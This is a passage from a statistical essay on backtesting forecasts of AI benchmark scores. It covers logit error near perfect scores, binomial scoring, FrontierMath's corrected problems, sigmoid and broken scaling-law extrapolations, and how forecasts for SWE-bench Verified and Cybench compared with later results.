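| Treatment | 90% against 100% | 100% against 97.6% | 85% against 97.6% |
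|---|---|---|---|
| Clip at 99% | −2.40 | +0.91 | −1.95 |
| Clip at 99.9% | −4.71 | +3.22 | −1.95 |
| Add half a problem | −2.32 | +1.12 | −1.63 |
| Error in points, for comparison | −10.0 | +2.4 | −12.6 |

Moving the limit from 99 to 99.9 percent nearly doubles the error of the first forecast, although neither the forecast nor the outcome has changed. The forecast of 100 is much better than the forecast of 85 when the limit is 99 percent, but much worse when it is 99.9.

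One such case can dominate an average. If nine forecasts have errors of 0.5 logits and the tenth is the forecast of 90 for a score of 100, the mean error is 0.69 with the lower limit and 0.92 with the higher limit. The median is 0.5 with either limit, so it is a good idea to report medians when some scores are perfect.

A clipping limit should at least depend on the number of tasks. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, clipping at 99 percent treats 495 solved tasks and 500 solved tasks as the same result. Setting the limit half a task below a perfect score, at 1 − 1/(2n) for n tasks, avoids this because only a perfect score exceeds it. For 41 problems, the limit is 98.8 percent.

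### Sampling noise on the logit scale

How much of a large logit error near the ceiling is noise? Multiplying the standard error of a score, √(p(1 − p)/n), by the slope of the logit, 1/(p(1 − p)), gives the approximate standard error of the logit:

standard error of logit ≈ 1 / √( np(1 − p) )

With 43 tasks, the standard error of the logit is 0.305 at a score of 50 percent and 0.70 at 95 percent. A benchmark would need about 226 tasks at 95 percent to match the precision that 43 tasks give at 50 percent.

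The square of the standard error also equals 1/(number solved) + 1/(number not solved), so it depends mostly on the smaller of the two counts. Astra's 40 successes and one failure give a standard error of √(1/40 + 1/1) = 1.01 logits. A one-logit miss on Astra's score is therefore within ordinary sampling noise, while the same miss in the middle of the scale is more than three standard errors. Scores this high are also unsteady between sources. OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5 at 87.8 percent and QbitAI lists it at 90.2, a difference of one problem, or 0.25 logits.

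The approximation fails near 0 and 100 percent. A model that solves each task with probability 0.95 has an 11 percent chance of solving all 43, which would make the uncorrected logit of its score infinite, so the logit's standard deviation is undefined. Error bars in percentage points can also extend below zero. Epoch AI reported Grok 4's score as 2 percent with a standard error of 2 percentage points, and two standard errors below that is -2 percent.

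These formulas assume that the tasks are a random sample from some larger collection. The noise is usually smaller when a model retakes the same test, because the same problems remain hard. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4 twice, once through the ChatGPT website and once through its own software. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, so four problems were solved in only one run. If problem i has probability pᵢ of being solved, the number solved in a single run has variance Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and two runs should differ on twice that many problems on average. Four differences therefore suggest a variance of about 2, or a standard deviation of 1.4 problems, compared with 2.3 from the binomial formula.

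Two runs under different conditions support only a rough estimate. Still, the smaller figure is relevant to forecasts of the score on this test, and the larger one to claims about research mathematics in general.

### Scoring the number of solved tasks

There is a way to avoid repairs altogether, which is to ask how probable the forecast made the count that occurred. If the forecast f is the chance of solving each task, the binomial distribution gives

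P(x solved out of n) = C(n, x) · fˣ · (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ˣ

where C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x tasks from n. It is the same for every forecaster and so has no effect on comparisons. When a model solves everything, the formula reduces to fⁿ, which is an ordinary number.

| Forecast | Probability of 40 out of 41 | Probability of 41 out of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.061 | 0.013 |
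| 95% | 0.263 | 0.122 |
| 99% | 0.274 | 0.662 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 |

If the outcome is 40 of 41, forecasts of 95 and 99 percent score almost equally on this measure. That seems right, because one failure in 41 is little evidence for either forecast over the other.

To turn the probability into an error, one takes its logarithm and compares it with the best value any forecast could have achieved. With a = x/n as the actual score, the penalty is

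x · ln( a / f ) + (n − x) · ln( (1 − a) / (1 − f) )

where a term with a count of zero is zero. These are the same two log ratios that make up the logit error, here weighted by the number of tasks solved and not solved. For small misses the penalty is about half the square of the logit error divided by its standard error. A miss of one logit therefore costs less near the ceiling, where the logit is noisier.

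The main weakness is the pair of assumptions that all tasks have the same chance of success and that their results are independent. GPT-5 Pro's two runs contradict the first assumption. If all 48 problems were equally hard, two independent runs that each solved six would have 0.75 solved problems in common on average, but these had four. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions Epoch AI keeps from OpenAI, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI can see. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 11 and 7 of them, respectively. Both models did worse on the problems OpenAI could see, so prior access is unlikely to explain the difference. The two groups probably differ in difficulty or in how many faulty problems they contain.

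Differences in difficulty alone make the number of solved problems vary less than the binomial formula predicts. Shared causes make it vary more, and they are the bigger risk for a forecaster. A new training method can raise a model's chances on every problem at once, and a forecaster who didn't foresee it will be wrong about all of them together. Yet the binomial penalty counts each task as a separate test of the forecast. The survey forecast a score of 88 percent on SWE-bench's 500 tasks, and the actual score was 80.9 percent. The penalty of about 10.4 means that this outcome was some 30,000 times less probable under the survey's forecast than under a forecast of 80.9 percent, which is far too harsh for a miss of seven points.

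Forecasters can protect themselves by giving a range of possible scores and averaging the binomial probability over it. Someone who considers every score from 80 to 100 percent equally likely gives a result of 41 out of 41 a probability of 0.12. A flat forecast of 90 percent, the middle of that range, gives it only 0.013. Averaging allows for perfect scores without assuming that the forecaster knew the success rate exactly.

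A forecast of exactly 0 or 100 percent can still receive an infinite penalty. As the table shows, this happens to a forecast of 100 percent if the model fails a single problem. The infinite penalty is easier to defend than an infinite logit for the outcome, because forecasters can avoid claiming certainty but can't prevent a model from getting a perfect score. The judge should check whether a forecast of 100 was rounded from a number such as 99.7.

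### When the problems themselves change

FrontierMath had far more faulty questions than its makers expected. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* gives the known rate of uncorrected errors as 2 percent and assumes 10 percent to be cautious. By 11 May 2026, a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. QbitAI reports that two AI models searched for suspicious problems and mathematicians checked each one. The corrected version followed on 12 June and addressed errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7.

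Epoch AI now estimates that 40 percent of the problems in the old Tier 4 had errors. If models fail every faulty problem, the highest possible score was about 60 percent, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 38 percent was 62.5 percent of that maximum. The published scores rise by 2.5 logits from GPT-5.4 Pro to Claude Fable 5, but by only 1.5 after the first score is rescaled. About two-fifths of the apparent progress between these two models therefore comes from the change of problems.

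Forecasts made before June 2026 were about scores on the old problems, so they can't be compared directly with the new scores. Suppose someone predicted 55 percent for September. Compared with Astra's 97.6 percent, that forecast is 42.6 points too low. Multiplying Astra's score by 0.6 gives a rough equivalent on the old problems of 58.5 percent, which reduces the error to about 3.5 points. The second figure is fairer, but it assumes that Astra would fail every faulty problem and that the corrected problems are as hard as the sound ones. Only a score on the old problems is a safe outcome. If nobody ran the new model on them, a backtest should leave the forecast out or report the converted error separately. The 2025 survey's forecast of 40 percent for FrontierMath needs no conversion, because its outcome of 40.7 percent also came from the old problems.

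In January 2026 Epoch AI found two faults in Tier 4. One was in the program that marked the answers. Fixing it produced a more accurate score for the same task, so a backtest should use the new score. The other was in the statement of a problem, and correcting it created a new task. Epoch AI reran the corrected problem only for models that had scored above 10 percent, so weaker models kept their results from the old wording. Two months earlier, it had allowed models ten times as many tokens (pieces of text) and rerun only some recent, strong models. A history of best scores can therefore mix results from different versions of the test, so a backtest should record the version number of each score.

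When Epoch AI combines benchmarks into an overall measure of ability, it treats the two versions as separate benchmarks, rescales the old scores for the error rate, and uses only the new score for a model that has both. This is sensible in hindsight, but using the rescaled scores in a backtest with a cut-off in March 2026 would be leakage, because no forecaster knew then that 40 percent of the problems were faulty. Such a backtest has to fit the method to the scores as they stood in March.

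To test whether a method works on clean data, a researcher could instead run all the older models on the corrected problems and backtest on those scores. The no-change forecast must then use the same scores. If it used the old 38 percent as the last observed score, its error against Astra's result would be 60 points, and almost any method would appear to have skill by comparison.

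## Extrapolating from GPT-3: straight lines, sigmoids and their first tests

Two early forecasting exercises tested the curve used to extrapolate scores. They mostly avoided the problem of changing tests because they compared models on the same questions. The first is Lukas Finnveden's blog post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020). OpenAI's paper on its language model GPT-3 had just reported benchmark results for eight models of increasing size, and Finnveden wanted to know how well larger models of the same kind would do.

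### Eight models and two kinds of curve

Finnveden used the paper's 11 benchmark categories, such as translation, arithmetic and reading comprehension, and rescaled each so that chance was 0 and the maximum was 1. He often guessed the maximum. Where he had a human score, he assumed the maximum was about 5 percent above it.

He plotted the scores against the logarithm of each model's loss rather than against model size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on the same 300 billion tokens, far more than the small ones needed, so a trend in size would have understated what larger models gain when their developer also chooses the right amount of data. He then used published scaling laws to estimate the computation needed to reach a lower loss. This method works only if two models with the same loss do about equally well on benchmarks, whatever mix of size and data produced that loss.

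Scores in most categories rose in nearly straight lines, so the data didn't show where they would level off. He extended them both with straight lines and with logistic sigmoids that run from 0 to 100 percent. The two are hard to tell apart at first. If a line is tangent to a sigmoid at 50 percent, the line is at 71 percent when the sigmoid reaches 70, at 85 when it reaches 80, and at an impossible 105 when it reaches 90.

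Finnveden suspected that on most datasets the straight lines would predict scores above 90 percent too early. He thought the sigmoids were a more sensible median guess, but more likely to be too low than too high, because the data still looked straight and might stay straight up to 80 or 90 percent. He called this speculation. He drew no lines for arithmetic, unscrambling words, or ANLI, a set of questions that people wrote to fool language models, because all three had clearly departed from a straight line. From the graphs, he estimated that near-maximum scores would require at least a thousandfold increase in computation.

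### The forecasts against PaLM and GPT-4

Google published results for PaLM, a much larger model, in 2022. In *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”*, Finnveden plotted its results on the old graph without refitting the sigmoids. In May 2023 he added PaLM-2 and GPT-4, this time fitting the curves to both GPT-3 and PaLM. OpenAI had reported GPT-4's score on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks he used.

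| Compared with the sigmoid | PaLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Above | SuperGLUE (a suite of language tasks) | ARC (school science) |
| On trend | Common-sense reasoning, reading | HellaSwag (everyday events) |
| Below | Sentence completion, Winograd (pronouns), question answering | WinoGrande (pronouns), DROP (reading and arithmetic) |
| Average | On trend | On trend |

PaLM-2 showed about the same pattern as PaLM. ANLI scores, which he had not extrapolated in 2020, rose sharply with PaLM. He found this unsurprising for a benchmark at the start of an S-curve.

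So the sigmoids were not too low on average. If anything they were too high, because, as Finnveden pointed out, two years of better training methods should have put PaLM above a curve fitted to GPT-3. He did not check the straight lines against the results. But a score near the maximum that matches the sigmoid is probably below a straight line fitted to the same data, so his first expectation looks better than his second.

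I would not put much weight on either verdict. Finnveden sorted the results into above, on and below trend without calculating errors, and a result near the ceiling can easily count as on trend. Google had not said how much computation PaLM-2 used, so Finnveden worked from a leak and put the equivalent between 3.9 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations, a factor of 3.6. If a benchmark score rises by one logit for every tenfold increase in computation, the predictions from those two estimates differ by 0.56 logits. That is almost 14 percentage points at a score of 50 percent, which would be obvious on a graph, but only 2 points at 95 percent. Finnveden described the GPT-4 comparison as a very noisy one on four almost saturated benchmarks.

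The forecasts also depended on the link between computation and loss. The 2023 version replaced the original scaling laws with the Chinchilla laws, which describe a better balance between model size and data. That change alone made the predicted progress faster, before he added any new scores. A forecast can miss because the benchmark curve is wrong or because the predicted loss is wrong, and the error in points doesn't distinguish between them. A backtest can separate the two by also computing the error with the new model's actual loss, if its developer publishes it.

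### Does speed near the floor predict speed near the ceiling?

A logistic sigmoid is symmetrical, so a benchmark that leaves the floor quickly must also approach the ceiling quickly. In the discussion of the 2023 update, a critic objected that sigmoids extrapolate badly, and recommended the broken neural scaling law, which Caballero, Gupta and colleagues had introduced in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). It joins several power laws smoothly at its transition points, called breaks. With one break, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100 percent, their formula for the failure rate reduces to

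failure rate = (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here x is the resource, such as computation, d is the location of the break, f is its smoothness and c is the slope after it. When x is small, the score is approximately c·f·(x/d)^(1/f), so 1/f sets the speed at which the score leaves the floor. When x is large, the failure rate is approximately (x/d)^(−c), so c sets the speed at which the score approaches the ceiling. The logistic sigmoid in ln x is the special case in which these two speeds are equal, c = 1/f.

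The table compares a logistic curve with a broken curve that leaves the floor at the same speed (1/f = 2) but approaches the ceiling half as fast (c = 1).

| x | Logistic curve | Broken curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 8.3% | 7.9% |
| 0.5 | 20.0% | 18.4% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 90.0% | 77.1% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 92.9% |

If the broken curve is true, a logistic curve fitted to the first three scores will forecast 87 or 88 percent for the fifth row, which is 10 or 11 points too high. An unknown ceiling does not cause this error, since both curves end at 100 percent.

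Finnveden interpreted the objection similarly, as a claim that improvement near chance level is weak evidence of how fast a model will approach the maximum score, and he found it plausible. He suggested fitting a power law only to scores above about 50 percent, but worried that the last few data points were too noisy to establish a trend by themselves.

The evidence for the broken curve is good where data are plentiful. Caballero and colleagues extrapolated error rates on 72 image-classification tasks with five formulas, and theirs was the most accurate on 50. It was also the most accurate on seven of ten tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tests. One of the other formulas was a generalised sigmoid that also allows different speeds at the two ends, so asymmetry alone doesn't explain the broken curve's advantage. They measured forecast error in log failure rate, which gives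 more weight to results near the ceiling.

But the general one-break formula has six constants, which is a lot to fit to Finnveden's eight models. Caballero and colleagues tried it on the same GPT-3 data, fitting seven model sizes to predict the eighth. This worked on some tasks, but they say that on many others the results varied so much between training runs that a forecaster would need considerably more than seven points. They also suggest discarding the earliest points when the data contain a sharp break, and choosing how many to discard by checking how well the fit predicts the last few points. With eight models, this would leave very few points to fit. Krajewski and colleagues, whose simple law did slightly better than the broken one in the tests above, also varied the cut-off between fitting and test runs. They found that the simple law's errors were generally more stable, though the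 broken law sometimes did better.

### Epoch AI's backtest

David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (Epoch AI, 2023) made the comparison by measurement rather than by eye. It covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures, spanning five orders of magnitude of computation, on BIG-Bench and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

Models from different developers use different mixes of size and data, so Owen first put them on a common scale. He used a scaling law to estimate each model's loss from its size and data, then converted that loss to scaled compute, the computation needed to reach it with the best possible mix. He held out the models with the most scaled compute, fitted a sigmoid to the rest, and compared its extension with the held-out scores. Because he split the models by scaled compute rather than by date, this tests whether scores follow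 computation. A forecast from release dates also has to account for how fast companies will add computation.

For benchmark averages, the mean absolute error was 6 percentage points when extrapolating to ten times more compute, and it grew with longer extrapolations. Epoch AI used the same curve to project that BIG-Bench scores would pass the human level of 80 percent at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, with about a 90 percent chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. The second figure is about eight times the first, so a curve that looks accurate in percentage points can still leave a wide range in the money and hardware needed to reach a given score.

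Later work found errors of a similar size. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) fitted curves to early checkpoints of a training run and predicted scores after about 18 times as many steps. A sigmoid in the logarithm of training steps had a root-mean-square error of 5.5 points, a curve based on loss had 5.9, and a measure built from expert solutions to the task had 2.4. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found forecasts useful up to a hundredfold increase in computation, with a relative error of about 10 percent. That error is in −ln(pass rate), so a forecast that is too low misses by 3.3 points when the actual pass rate is 50 percent and by half a point when it is 95 percent.

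Owen's baselines were chance and a simple average for each task, and the sigmoid clearly beat both on single tasks. Neither is hard to beat while scores are rising. Suppose successive models score 30, 45 and 60 percent on a task and the next one scores 73. The average of the first three misses by 28 points, and a no-change forecast of 60 misses by 13. A curve that predicts 88 misses by 15, so it easily beats the average but loses to the no-change forecast, which gives it negative skill by the definition used here. The comparison with the averages shows that scaled compute carries information about the scores, but not that the sigmoid would have beaten a no-change forecast.

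### What an average of six points hides

A 6-point miss near the middle of the scale, such as 47 percent against 53, is 0.24 logits, while a miss between 92 and 98 percent is 1.45 logits, about six times as much. This difference matters when the curve is used to estimate how much computation a given score requires. If a benchmark gains one logit per tenfold increase in computation, the first miss puts that estimate off by a factor of 1.7 and the second by a factor of 28. A mean error in points over held-out models at different score levels counts both misses equally.

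An average over tasks can rise steadily even when each task improves abruptly. Suppose five tasks each rise from 8 to 92 percent within a single tenfold increase in computation, and each rise starts one tenfold after the one before. The average score then climbs by about 20 points per tenfold, almost in a straight line from 10 to 90 percent. A forecaster could predict the average correctly by extending that line, but could not tell from a task's flat scores when they would start to rise. This may partly explain why so many of Finnveden's categories looked straight. He had noticed the opposite effect in his data. Arithmetic had ten benchmarks while the typical category had four or five, so its sudden rise bent the overall average upwards until he weighted the categories equally.

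As the example would suggest, the fit predicted more than half of the individual tasks in Epoch AI's backtest with less than 10 percent error, but very large errors were much more common than the typical error would imply. Multiple-choice tasks were especially likely to have these large errors. In an average across tasks, predicting one task 30 points too high cancels out predicting another 30 points too low.

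A year earlier, Vance's blog post *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* had reported a much more discouraging result. Vance tested whether the tasks that gained most from one increase in model size also gained most from the next. The correlation between the two gains was zero for DeepMind's Gopher models. Readers objected that percentages compress differences near 0 and 100 percent, so Vance repeated the calculation in logits and again found a correlation of zero.

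Noise explains part of this. Suppose that each task has its own steady gain per step, with variance S across tasks, and that each score carries independent noise with variance N. The noise in the middle score raises one gain and lowers the other, so

correlation between gains = (S − N) / (S + 2N)

The correlation is −0.5 for pure noise and zero when S equals N, so a zero can mean that tasks really do differ but the noise is just as large. Vance knew the two could cancel but thought it unlikely that they would do so exactly in every dataset. That is a fair reply, although a second comparison, for PaLM, showed a faint relationship, with an R-squared of 0.04. Epoch AI's explanation is that earlier analyses used too few models. Three points per task give little information about an S-curve on any scale.

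### Before, during and after the steep part

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) also fits sigmoids to pass rates and describes the curve in three phases. Before the rise, a forecaster has to predict when it will begin; during the rise, where the curve will bend; and after it, how quickly the remaining failures will disappear.

Data from one phase of growth are a poor guide to the next, as the ceiling of SWE-bench Verified has already shown. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) finds that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, to after it. *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict* attributes this to a damping of growth that may not show in early data. Epoch AI reports the same limit at the low end of the curve, where data from weak models alone cannot support a forecast far into a steep rise.

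Caballero and colleagues trained a small model to add four-digit numbers, and its performance began to improve steeply at about 415 training examples. They could extrapolate the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the same curve without noise, they still needed runs with at least 415, so more runs from before the steep improvement would not have helped.

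One possible way around this is to raise small models' scores above the floor artificially. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) gives models hints of varying strength, fits a single curve to computation and hint level, and uses it to predict scores without hints. Its sigmoid stays flat at the floor until a separate emergence point. The method needs new test runs, so it can't be applied to a history of published scores.

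The phases matter for a backtest because the same mistake in logits produces a different error in percentage points in each phase. In the table, the score gains 1.5 logits over the forecast period, while the forecaster expects a gain of 0.75.

| Phase | Last score | Forecast | Outcome | Error in points | Skill in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5% | 10.0% | 19.1% | −9.1 | 0.36 |
| During | 35% | 53.3% | 70.7% | −17.4 | 0.51 |
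| After | 90% | 95.0% | 97.6% | −2.6 | 0.66 |

The logit error is −0.75 and the skill in logits is 0.50 in every row. In points, the mean absolute error is 9.7, but this depends on how many test cases come from each phase. If most of the benchmarks in a backtest were nearly solved, a method that always predicts half the progress would have a small error and a high skill.

Reporting the phases separately fixes this, but one has to sort the benchmarks by their last score before the cut-off. If one sorts by outcome, the late group contains only benchmarks that reached a high score. Benchmarks where a sigmoid predicted saturation but progress stalled end up in another group, so the method looks better at predicting saturation than it is.

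### Fitting to raw scores or to logits

Everything so far concerns how to judge a sigmoid, but the choice of scale also affects how one fits it. Least squares picks the steepness b and position c that make the sum of squared errors smallest, and those errors can be in scores or in logits:

- on raw scores: Σ ( p − σ(bx + c) )²
- on logits: Σ ( logit(p) − (bx + c) )²

Fitting to raw scores and fitting to logits would give the same sigmoid if the scores lay exactly on one. Real scores don't, and the two methods weight errors differently. For a score p, written as a fraction, an error in p is roughly the logit error times p(1 − p). Fitting to raw scores is therefore approximately the same as fitting to logits with each squared error multiplied by (p(1 − p))². A score of 90 percent then gets about an eighth of the weight of a score of 50 percent, and a score of 98 percent gets less than a hundredth.

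Here are both fits for three equally spaced models that score 1, 20 and 60 percent, with the forecast for a fourth.

| Model | Actual score | Fit to raw scores | Fit to logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| 2 | 20% | 18.9% | 13.5% |
| 3 | 60% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| 4 | to be forecast | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The raw fit gives little weight to the first model and predicts more than three times its actual score. The logit fit gives that model more weight and misses the other two by 5 or 6 points. For the fourth model, the logit fit forecasts fewer than half as many failures as the raw fit. Both are "the sigmoid fit" to these data, so a backtest must state the fitting scale to be reproducible.

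The logit fit is also sensitive to small changes in low scores. If the benchmark has 100 tasks and the first model solves two of them instead of one, the logit forecast for the fourth model drops from 95.9 to 93.5 percent, while the raw forecast drops only from 90.8 to 90.6. If a weak model does worse than chance, its rescaled score is negative and has no logit. Dropping such results, as Krajewski and colleagues did with runs less than five points above guessing, removes much of the noise, but near the cut-off it keeps lucky runs and discards unlucky ones, which makes early scores look too high and the rise too gentle.

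If scores strayed from the curve only because of sampling noise, the right weight for a squared logit error would be n·p(1 − p), the inverse of the error's variance. This weighting falls between those of the raw and logit fits. It gives a score of 90 percent 0.36 times the weight of a score of 50 percent, compared with 0.13 times in the raw fit and equal weight in the logit fit. Fitting the curve to the counts of solved and unsolved tasks by maximum likelihood applies these weights automatically and works with scores of exactly 0 and 100 percent. But models also stray from the curve because they differ in training data and method, and the binomial weights give large benchmarks too much influence when there is scatter of this kind.

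A forecaster can fit a curve on one scale and score its extrapolations on another. Caballero and colleagues fitted their curves to ln(1 + failure rate) but scored the extrapolations in ln(failure rate). ln(1 + failure rate) is close to a raw scale because its slope varies only by a factor of two between 0 and 1. Using two scales is legitimate as long as the choice does not depend on the held-out scores. A forecaster who fits on both scales and reports whichever fit predicts the held-out models better has used those models for fitting, and needs another set to test the result.

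## SWE-bench and Cybench forecasts from release dates: from backtest to outcome

Most papers stop at the backtest, so few can be used to compare a method's backtest error with its error on later scores. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark, Scheurer and Hobbhahn, February 2025) can be used this way because it also forecast agent benchmark scores for January 2026, which has now passed.

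### From date to score in two steps

Developers no longer publish the training computation of most frontier models, so Pimpale and colleagues base their forecasts on release dates. A straight line predicts a measure of general capability, E, from the date t, and a sigmoid with its ceiling fixed at 1 converts that capability into a benchmark score:

E = mt + k

p = σ(bE + c)

They tried two measures of capability. One is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Under the standard Elo formula, a model that leads by D points should win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)) of the votes, so a model 100 points ahead should win 64 percent. The other is the first principal component (PC-1), a weighted sum of a model's benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much of the difference between models as a single number can.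 Elo ratings have no upper limit, but a weighted sum of capped scores is itself capped, so a straight line fitted to PC-1 over time must eventually predict impossible values.

Substituting the first equation into the second gives p = σ(bmt + bk + c), which is a logistic curve in time. Fitting a sigmoid directly to release dates, without the capability measure, gives a curve of the same shape. The two methods can still give different forecasts because the two-step method estimates the pace of progress from a measure that all the benchmarks share, rather than from the few noisy scores on each one.

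### The backtest

The backtest covers 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. It uses an expanding window, the kind of rolling test that keeps all the older data. The errors on frontier models were as follows, with scores written as shares between 0 and 1:

| Route | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Date → PC-1 → score | 0.082 |
| Date → Elo → score | 0.095 |
| Date → score | 0.125 |

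Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo route for their forecasts, although it came second. Almost every publicly available frontier model has an Elo rating, but many lack some of the benchmark scores that PC-1 needs. The choice probably sacrificed little accuracy, since a difference of 0.013 means almost nothing with so few frontier models. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge the small number of models and the short test windows. Short windows make a method look more accurate than it will be over a longer period, because the error from misjudging the pace of progress grows with time.

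### What an error of 0.08 means

The root-mean-square error is the square root of the average squared error:

RMSE = √( mean of (f − a)² )

RMSE gives large misses extra weight because it squares each error. Four forecasts that miss by 2, 2, 2 and 16 points have an RMSE of 8.2 points, while their mean absolute error is 5.5. An RMSE of 0.082 could therefore come from a method that is always about 8 points off or from one that is usually close but sometimes misses by much more.

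The seriousness of an 8-point miss also depends on the score:

| Forecast | Outcome | Logit error | Actual odds divided by forecast odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | −1.04 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 58% | −0.32 | 1.4 |
| 80% | 88% | −0.61 | 1.8 |
| 89% | 97% | −1.39 | 4.0 |

Most scores in the backtest were far below 100 percent. Only those on IFEval, a test of whether models follow instructions exactly, reached 87 percent. The backtest is therefore weak evidence of how accurate forecasts are on nearly solved benchmarks, yet the forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 87 percent.

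### January 2026

The paper gives a low and a high forecast for each benchmark. The low forecast assumes little elicitation (effort to get the best performance out of a model), and the high forecast is for the best agents anyone has built. The outcomes below are for Claude Opus 4.5, from Anthropic's November 2025 report on the model. The skill columns use starting scores of 62 percent for SWE-bench Verified and 45 percent for Cybench.

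| Benchmark | High forecast | Outcome | Points | Logit error | Skill in points | Skill in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 80.9% | +6.1 | +0.46 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Cybench | 66% | 82% | −16.0 | −0.85 | 0.57 | 0.50 |

Both forecasts were clearly better than assuming no change, and they missed in the same directions as the 2025 survey's medians of 88 and 62 percent. The SWE-bench error is a little uncertain because the paper's abstract gives the forecast as 87 percent but its list of contributions gives 85. A forecast of 85 would have been only 4.1 points, or 0.29 logits, too high.

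The RMSE of these two forecasts is 12.1 points, against 9.5 in the backtest. Two forecasts are too few to show that the typical error is larger than the backtest suggested. The third forecast, for RE-Bench, was 0.73 against an outcome of 1.13, or 35 percent too low. It does not belong in the same average because RE-Bench scores can exceed 1. For the same reason, a curve that levels off at 1 would suit RE-Bench badly, since it could never predict a score of 1.13.

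### Why the signs matter

Most of the error is specific to each benchmark. The two signed errors average −5.0 points, or −0.20 logits, which suggests that the method is slightly too cautious, but raising both forecasts by 5 points would reduce the RMSE only from 12.1 to 11.1. The SWE-bench forecast would then be 11 points too high and the Cybench forecast 11 points too low.

The signs also help to show where the method went wrong. Both forecasts depend on the same predicted Elo rating, so the error on each benchmark has two parts:

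logit error = b × (forecast Elo − actual Elo) + error from the benchmark's own curve

The steepness b is positive for both benchmarks, so if faster general progress than expected had been the only source of error, both forecasts would have been too low. Since one was too high and the other too low, at least one error must come from the step from Elo to score, or from the way developers ran the tests. Slightly faster progress than expected might explain the average of −0.20, but it would not explain the SWE-bench result.

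The backtest could not have revealed this. Squaring removes the signs, so the RMSE is the same whether a method is too high on one benchmark and too low on another or too low on both. Publishing the average signed error for each benchmark would have fixed that. More seriously, the backtest could not measure the error caused by scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and limits how long it may work. SWE-bench and Cybench scores depend on the scaffold as well as the model, but none of the six leaderboard benchmarks requires an agent that uses tools, and the leaderboard runs every model with the same software.

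Cybench's low early scores were a further problem. No model solved more than 20 percent of the tasks in the paper's own runs, so those runs came before or at the start of the steep part of the curve. With 40 tasks, the sampling noise at 20 percent is about 0.4 logits, which makes it hard to estimate how steep the curve will be.

### When the scores reached 90 percent

Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the best agents would reach 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Their central estimate was around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The first published score known to exceed 90 percent, Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9 percent, appeared in a report dated 7 April 2026, about a month after the central estimate.

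That date depends on Anthropic's test of its own model. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) notes that the model was unreleased and nobody had independently verified the figures. Among released models, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6 percent on 16 April, according to the directory There's An AI For That, and Claude Opus 5 scored 96.0 percent in July. If only released models count, the crossing probably came between those dates, which is also well within the interval.

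The forecast looks much better judged by its date, which was off by one month, than by its score, which was off by 6.1 points. At a pace of one logit a year, the January error of 0.46 logits would have delayed the crossing by five and a half months, to late summer. The forecast date was close partly because the best published score, after staying near 81 percent from November to February, rose 13 points with a single model.

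For Cybench, the 95 percent interval ran from April 2026 to April 2029. Anthropic reported 93 percent for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, two months before the interval began, and declared the benchmark saturated. The forecast clearly failed, and the failure is worse than the 16-point miss in January suggests, because even a three-year interval did not contain the date.

### How much of the error comes from the test?

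Anthropic has published three different Cybench results for Opus 4.5. In February it ran fewer tasks than in November. In April it dropped more tasks and corrected grading errors. Anthropic says the grader had marked some successful answers as wrong.

| Anthropic's report | Tasks | Opus 4.5 score | Error of the 66% forecast | Logit error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 39 | 82% | −16 points | −0.85 |
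| February 2026 | 37 | 79% | −13 points | −0.66 |
| April 2026 | 35 | 89% | −23 points | −1.43 |

The logit error more than doubles between February and April, although the forecast and the model are the same. But the forecast is too low in every row, so these changes alone cannot explain the miss. If Anthropic had only left out two tasks that the model always solved, the score would have fallen from 82 percent to about 81, not 79, so something else in the test probably changed too.

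Reporting choices matter much less for the SWE-bench outcome. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9 percent, averaged over five runs, without extended thinking and 80.6 percent with it. In extended thinking, a model reasons at length before it acts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested GPT-5 on only 477 of the 500 tasks. Leaving out 23 tasks that a model would have failed raises a score of about 72 percent to 75, but Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 on all 500.

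Scaffolds can make a larger difference. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares OpenAI models on this harder benchmark in a plain command-line agent and in OpenAI's Codex software. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5 percent in the plain agent and 54.7 percent in Codex. A much smaller version of the model scored 37.4 and 52.1 percent, a difference of 0.60 logits, which is larger than the error of the SWE-bench Verified forecast.

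### The forecast for simple agents

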